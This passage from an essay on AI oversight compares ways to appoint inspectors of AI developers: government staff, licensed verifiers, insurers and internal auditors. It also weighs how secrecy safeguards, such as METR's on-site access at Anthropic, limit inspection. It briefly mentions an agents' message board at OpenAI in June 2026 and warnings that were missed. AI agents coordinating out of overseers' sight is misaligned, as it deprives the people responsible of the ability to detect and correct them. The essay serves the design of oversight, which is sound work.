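Governments can avoid the problem of who should choose the inspectors by sending their own staff. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that could have been picked but weren't.

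Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent, and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales and no effect on the companies' survival. The larger fall in costs makes it less likely that inspected companies were just leaving more injuries unreported, since expensive injuries are hard to hide.

This study is good evidence that inspection doesn't have to damage the companies it is meant to improve, as opponents often argue it does. But the California inspectors were looking for familiar hazards such as unguarded machines. An AI inspector who doesn't yet know which hazards to look for may achieve less per visit.

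The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. They can walk into the control room or a maintenance meeting without an appointment. They work for the commission, which has traditionally moved them to another plant after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. Industry fees cover most of the commission's budget. This suggests that companies can pay for inspection without weakening it, as long as they can't choose the inspector or withhold the money.

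Even resident inspectors miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a roughly football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had spread for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The inspectors had the right to look, but nobody at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put together the signs of where to look. OpenAI's responders had a similar problem when they saw the agents' message board in June 2026.

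### Four ways to appoint an inspector

Lawmakers could leave the choice of inspector to the developer, license private verifiers, send officials or make developers buy insurance. The table compares these designs.

| Inspector | Independence | Expertise | Secrecy | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | Weak: the developer can hire someone else next time | As good as the developer wants it to be | Strong: the developer writes the terms | None beyond the contract |
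| Licensed private verifier | Weak if the developer chooses it; better if the state assigns it | Potentially good, but few teams qualify | Depends on the contract and the licence | Indirect: it can refuse a certificate |
| Government supervisor | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Hard to recruit on public pay | Legal duties of secrecy, but one agency holds every company's secrets | Strong: it can demand records and punish a refusal |
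| Insurer with its own money at stake | Fairly strong: misjudging a risk costs it money | Few past losses to learn from | Depends on the contract | Strong only if insurance is compulsory |

Several recent bills use licensed private verifiers, which their supporters call independent verification organisations. The state chooses the safety outcomes, and licensed verifiers compete to certify that developers meet them, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Supporters such as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials and can update their standards faster.

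The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain such verifiers, who would audit how each developer manages risk and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813 instead proposed protecting developers from certain lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the attorney general. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed, though press reports conflict on what happened to it. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in 2026 that lets the state approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates help a company in court but don't fully protect it.

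AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under these laws. Competition among verifiers could then lower standards. If four of five licensed verifiers would insist on a two-month delay and the fifth wouldn't, a developer in a hurry would hire the fifth. Protection from lawsuits strengthens the incentive to find a lenient verifier, because a certificate could save the developer billions in damages. Connecticut's partial protection weakens that incentive and lets a court decide that a certificate was undeserved.

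A licensing body could watch for lenient verifiers. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a licence, modelled on the US board that has inspected the auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal. The small number of developers again makes leniency hard to detect. If strict verifiers found a serious problem in one audit out of five, each would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding none in 20 audits, so a verifier with that record would look suspicious. But a verifier that does two audits a year would take ten years to reach 20.

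California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors through which people could report an auditor's misconduct. Developers would still choose their own auditors.

After Enron, Congress also took the choice of auditor away from the managers of listed companies and gave it to a committee of independent directors. AI developers could do the same without a new law. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, could select the company's evaluators, set their questions and decide whether to renew their contracts. The company would still pay, but managers could no longer replace the evaluators who examine their work.

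### Insurers as inspectors

AI Frontiers favours compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that wrongly judges a developer to be careful has to pay when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to find out how careful the developer really is. The idea has worked before. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. As Koivula and Tlaie recount, the association grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect everything from cars to medical devices.

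An insurer might cover a developer for up to $5 billion per failure. At the failure rates used earlier, it would expect to pay $150 million a year for a careless developer (3 per cent of $5 billion) and $50 million for a careful one (1 per cent). Telling the two apart is therefore worth up to $100 million a year to the insurer, enough to pay for a large team of inspectors.

However, the insurer pays only when someone makes a claim. If three-quarters of failures stay hidden, the expected payments fall to $37.5 million and $12.5 million, so the information is worth only $25 million to the insurer. It would send its inspectors where claims come from, so it might examine the public chatbot closely and neglect the internal agents. It also loses the same $5 billion whether a failure does $5 billion or $500 billion of damage, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the worst disasters.

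Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI premiums are hard to set because a serious failure could affect many companies and countries at once. They think insurance will encourage good assessments only if the law makes clear who is liable for the harm.

Insurers therefore seem better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as agents breaking into customers' systems, than to rare catastrophes or failures that never leave the company. A government supervisor is better suited to rare catastrophes and internal failures because she can act without waiting for a claim. She may need help from private specialists, whom her agency could choose and pay.

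### What secrecy costs

The usual safeguards for a developer's secrets reduce the danger of leaks, but each of them also makes the inspection a little worse.

Having inspectors read on site, using company devices, keeps documents from leaving the building. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic has given METR's six staff an office and company hardware. A company can usually record what people open on its laptops, so an inspector who reads through one server's logs may reveal what she suspects. She may also be unable to install her own software. If she has to search a million records using only the company's model, she depends on a system she is there to check. She could ask that logs of her activity go only to the company's security staff, and that she be allowed to run at least one model from another developer.

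Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, under a stricter nondisclosure agreement. That leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. They also mention AI-written summaries of material too sensitive to share. These would protect secrets better, but an inspector who reads only a summary can't tell what it leaves out, and the summaries in the Hugging Face investigation contained many errors.

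According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic normally withholds its model architectures from METR because evaluators may also work for rivals, though it says it will try to share them after an internal review when the matter justifies it. Other METR staff can't see the work of METR's team at Anthropic, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but if the team finds odd behaviour, a METR researcher who has seen the same behaviour at another company may never hear about it.

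A ban on working for rivals would do more harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, which no evaluator could have done under an exclusive contract. If each developer had exclusive use of one of the few qualified teams, no team would be left to give a second opinion. A narrower ban could last a year and apply only to people who have seen a particular secret.

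The remaining safeguard is a confidential full report with a public summary. Brundage and colleagues would send the complete report to the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator, and publish a shorter version. The public then has to trust the evaluator about what is missing. METR states in its risk report that, except where noted, it redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum would also put a time limit on redactions. Developers would lose little, because many technical secrets lose their value within a couple of years, and readers could eventually check whether the missing passages were as harmless as they had been told.

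Anthropic justifies its arrangement with METR by comparing it to the government examiners who work inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. In the United States, examiners' reports on a bank are confidential, but examiners can still change what the bank does because their agency can give it orders. METR can only publish what it finds, and public access to findings matters more when the inspector has less power.

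Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the highest tier so far. It makes sense to show more to people who have proved they can keep secrets, but an evaluator that wants to move up needs Anthropic's good opinion, so it has the same reason to be tactful as an auditor who wants another contract. Published criteria for promotion would help, particularly if they covered security and skill but not how well the evaluator and Anthropic had got along.

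### Auditors on the company's own staff

Some of the secrecy problem goes away if the auditors are employees. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe an internal audit department, which is standard at banks and listed companies. Its staff check whether the company's controls work, and they report directly to the board, not to the managers they audit. They work at the company all year and in principle can see everything.

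Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit. Audits of a model's behaviour give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date as soon as the model changes. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as logging and access controls, last longer, and people trained in ordinary IT auditing can do much of the work. Audits of governance, such as checks on who can stop a test at night, are the cheapest and last longest. Outside evaluators have concentrated on models, and there is little evidence that anyone checks the rest of the company in the same way. Most of the missed warnings at OpenAI in May and June 2026 were failures of systems and governance, which an internal auditor could have found without expertise in models.

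An internal audit department would also give a board committee people whose job is to find out what managers haven't mentioned. OpenAI's safety committee seems to lack such people. The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages serious risks properly, and an internal audit department could do this.

But internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries and often their shares, and they may hope for a better job there. A board can protect them by requiring its consent before anyone dismisses the head of internal audit. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work by Schuett, who doubted that an internal audit department could stay independent at a fast-moving company run by its founders, as Anthropic is. Internal auditors' reports also go no further than the board. If the directors decide that a problem can wait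 until after a launch, the auditor has done her job and outsiders don't know about the problem.

An outside inspector could use the internal auditors' work by checking a sample of it, much as the technical team in Gujarat checked the auditors' measurements. Reviewing 1,000 incident records a year at half a day each would keep two or three internal auditors busy. The inspector could redo 59 of those reviews, as in the earlier example, and if she agreed with every one, she could conclude that the internal auditors had probably misjudged fewer than 5 per cent of the records. To learn whether the directors had acted on the auditors' reports to the board, she would also need to see those reports and the board's replies.
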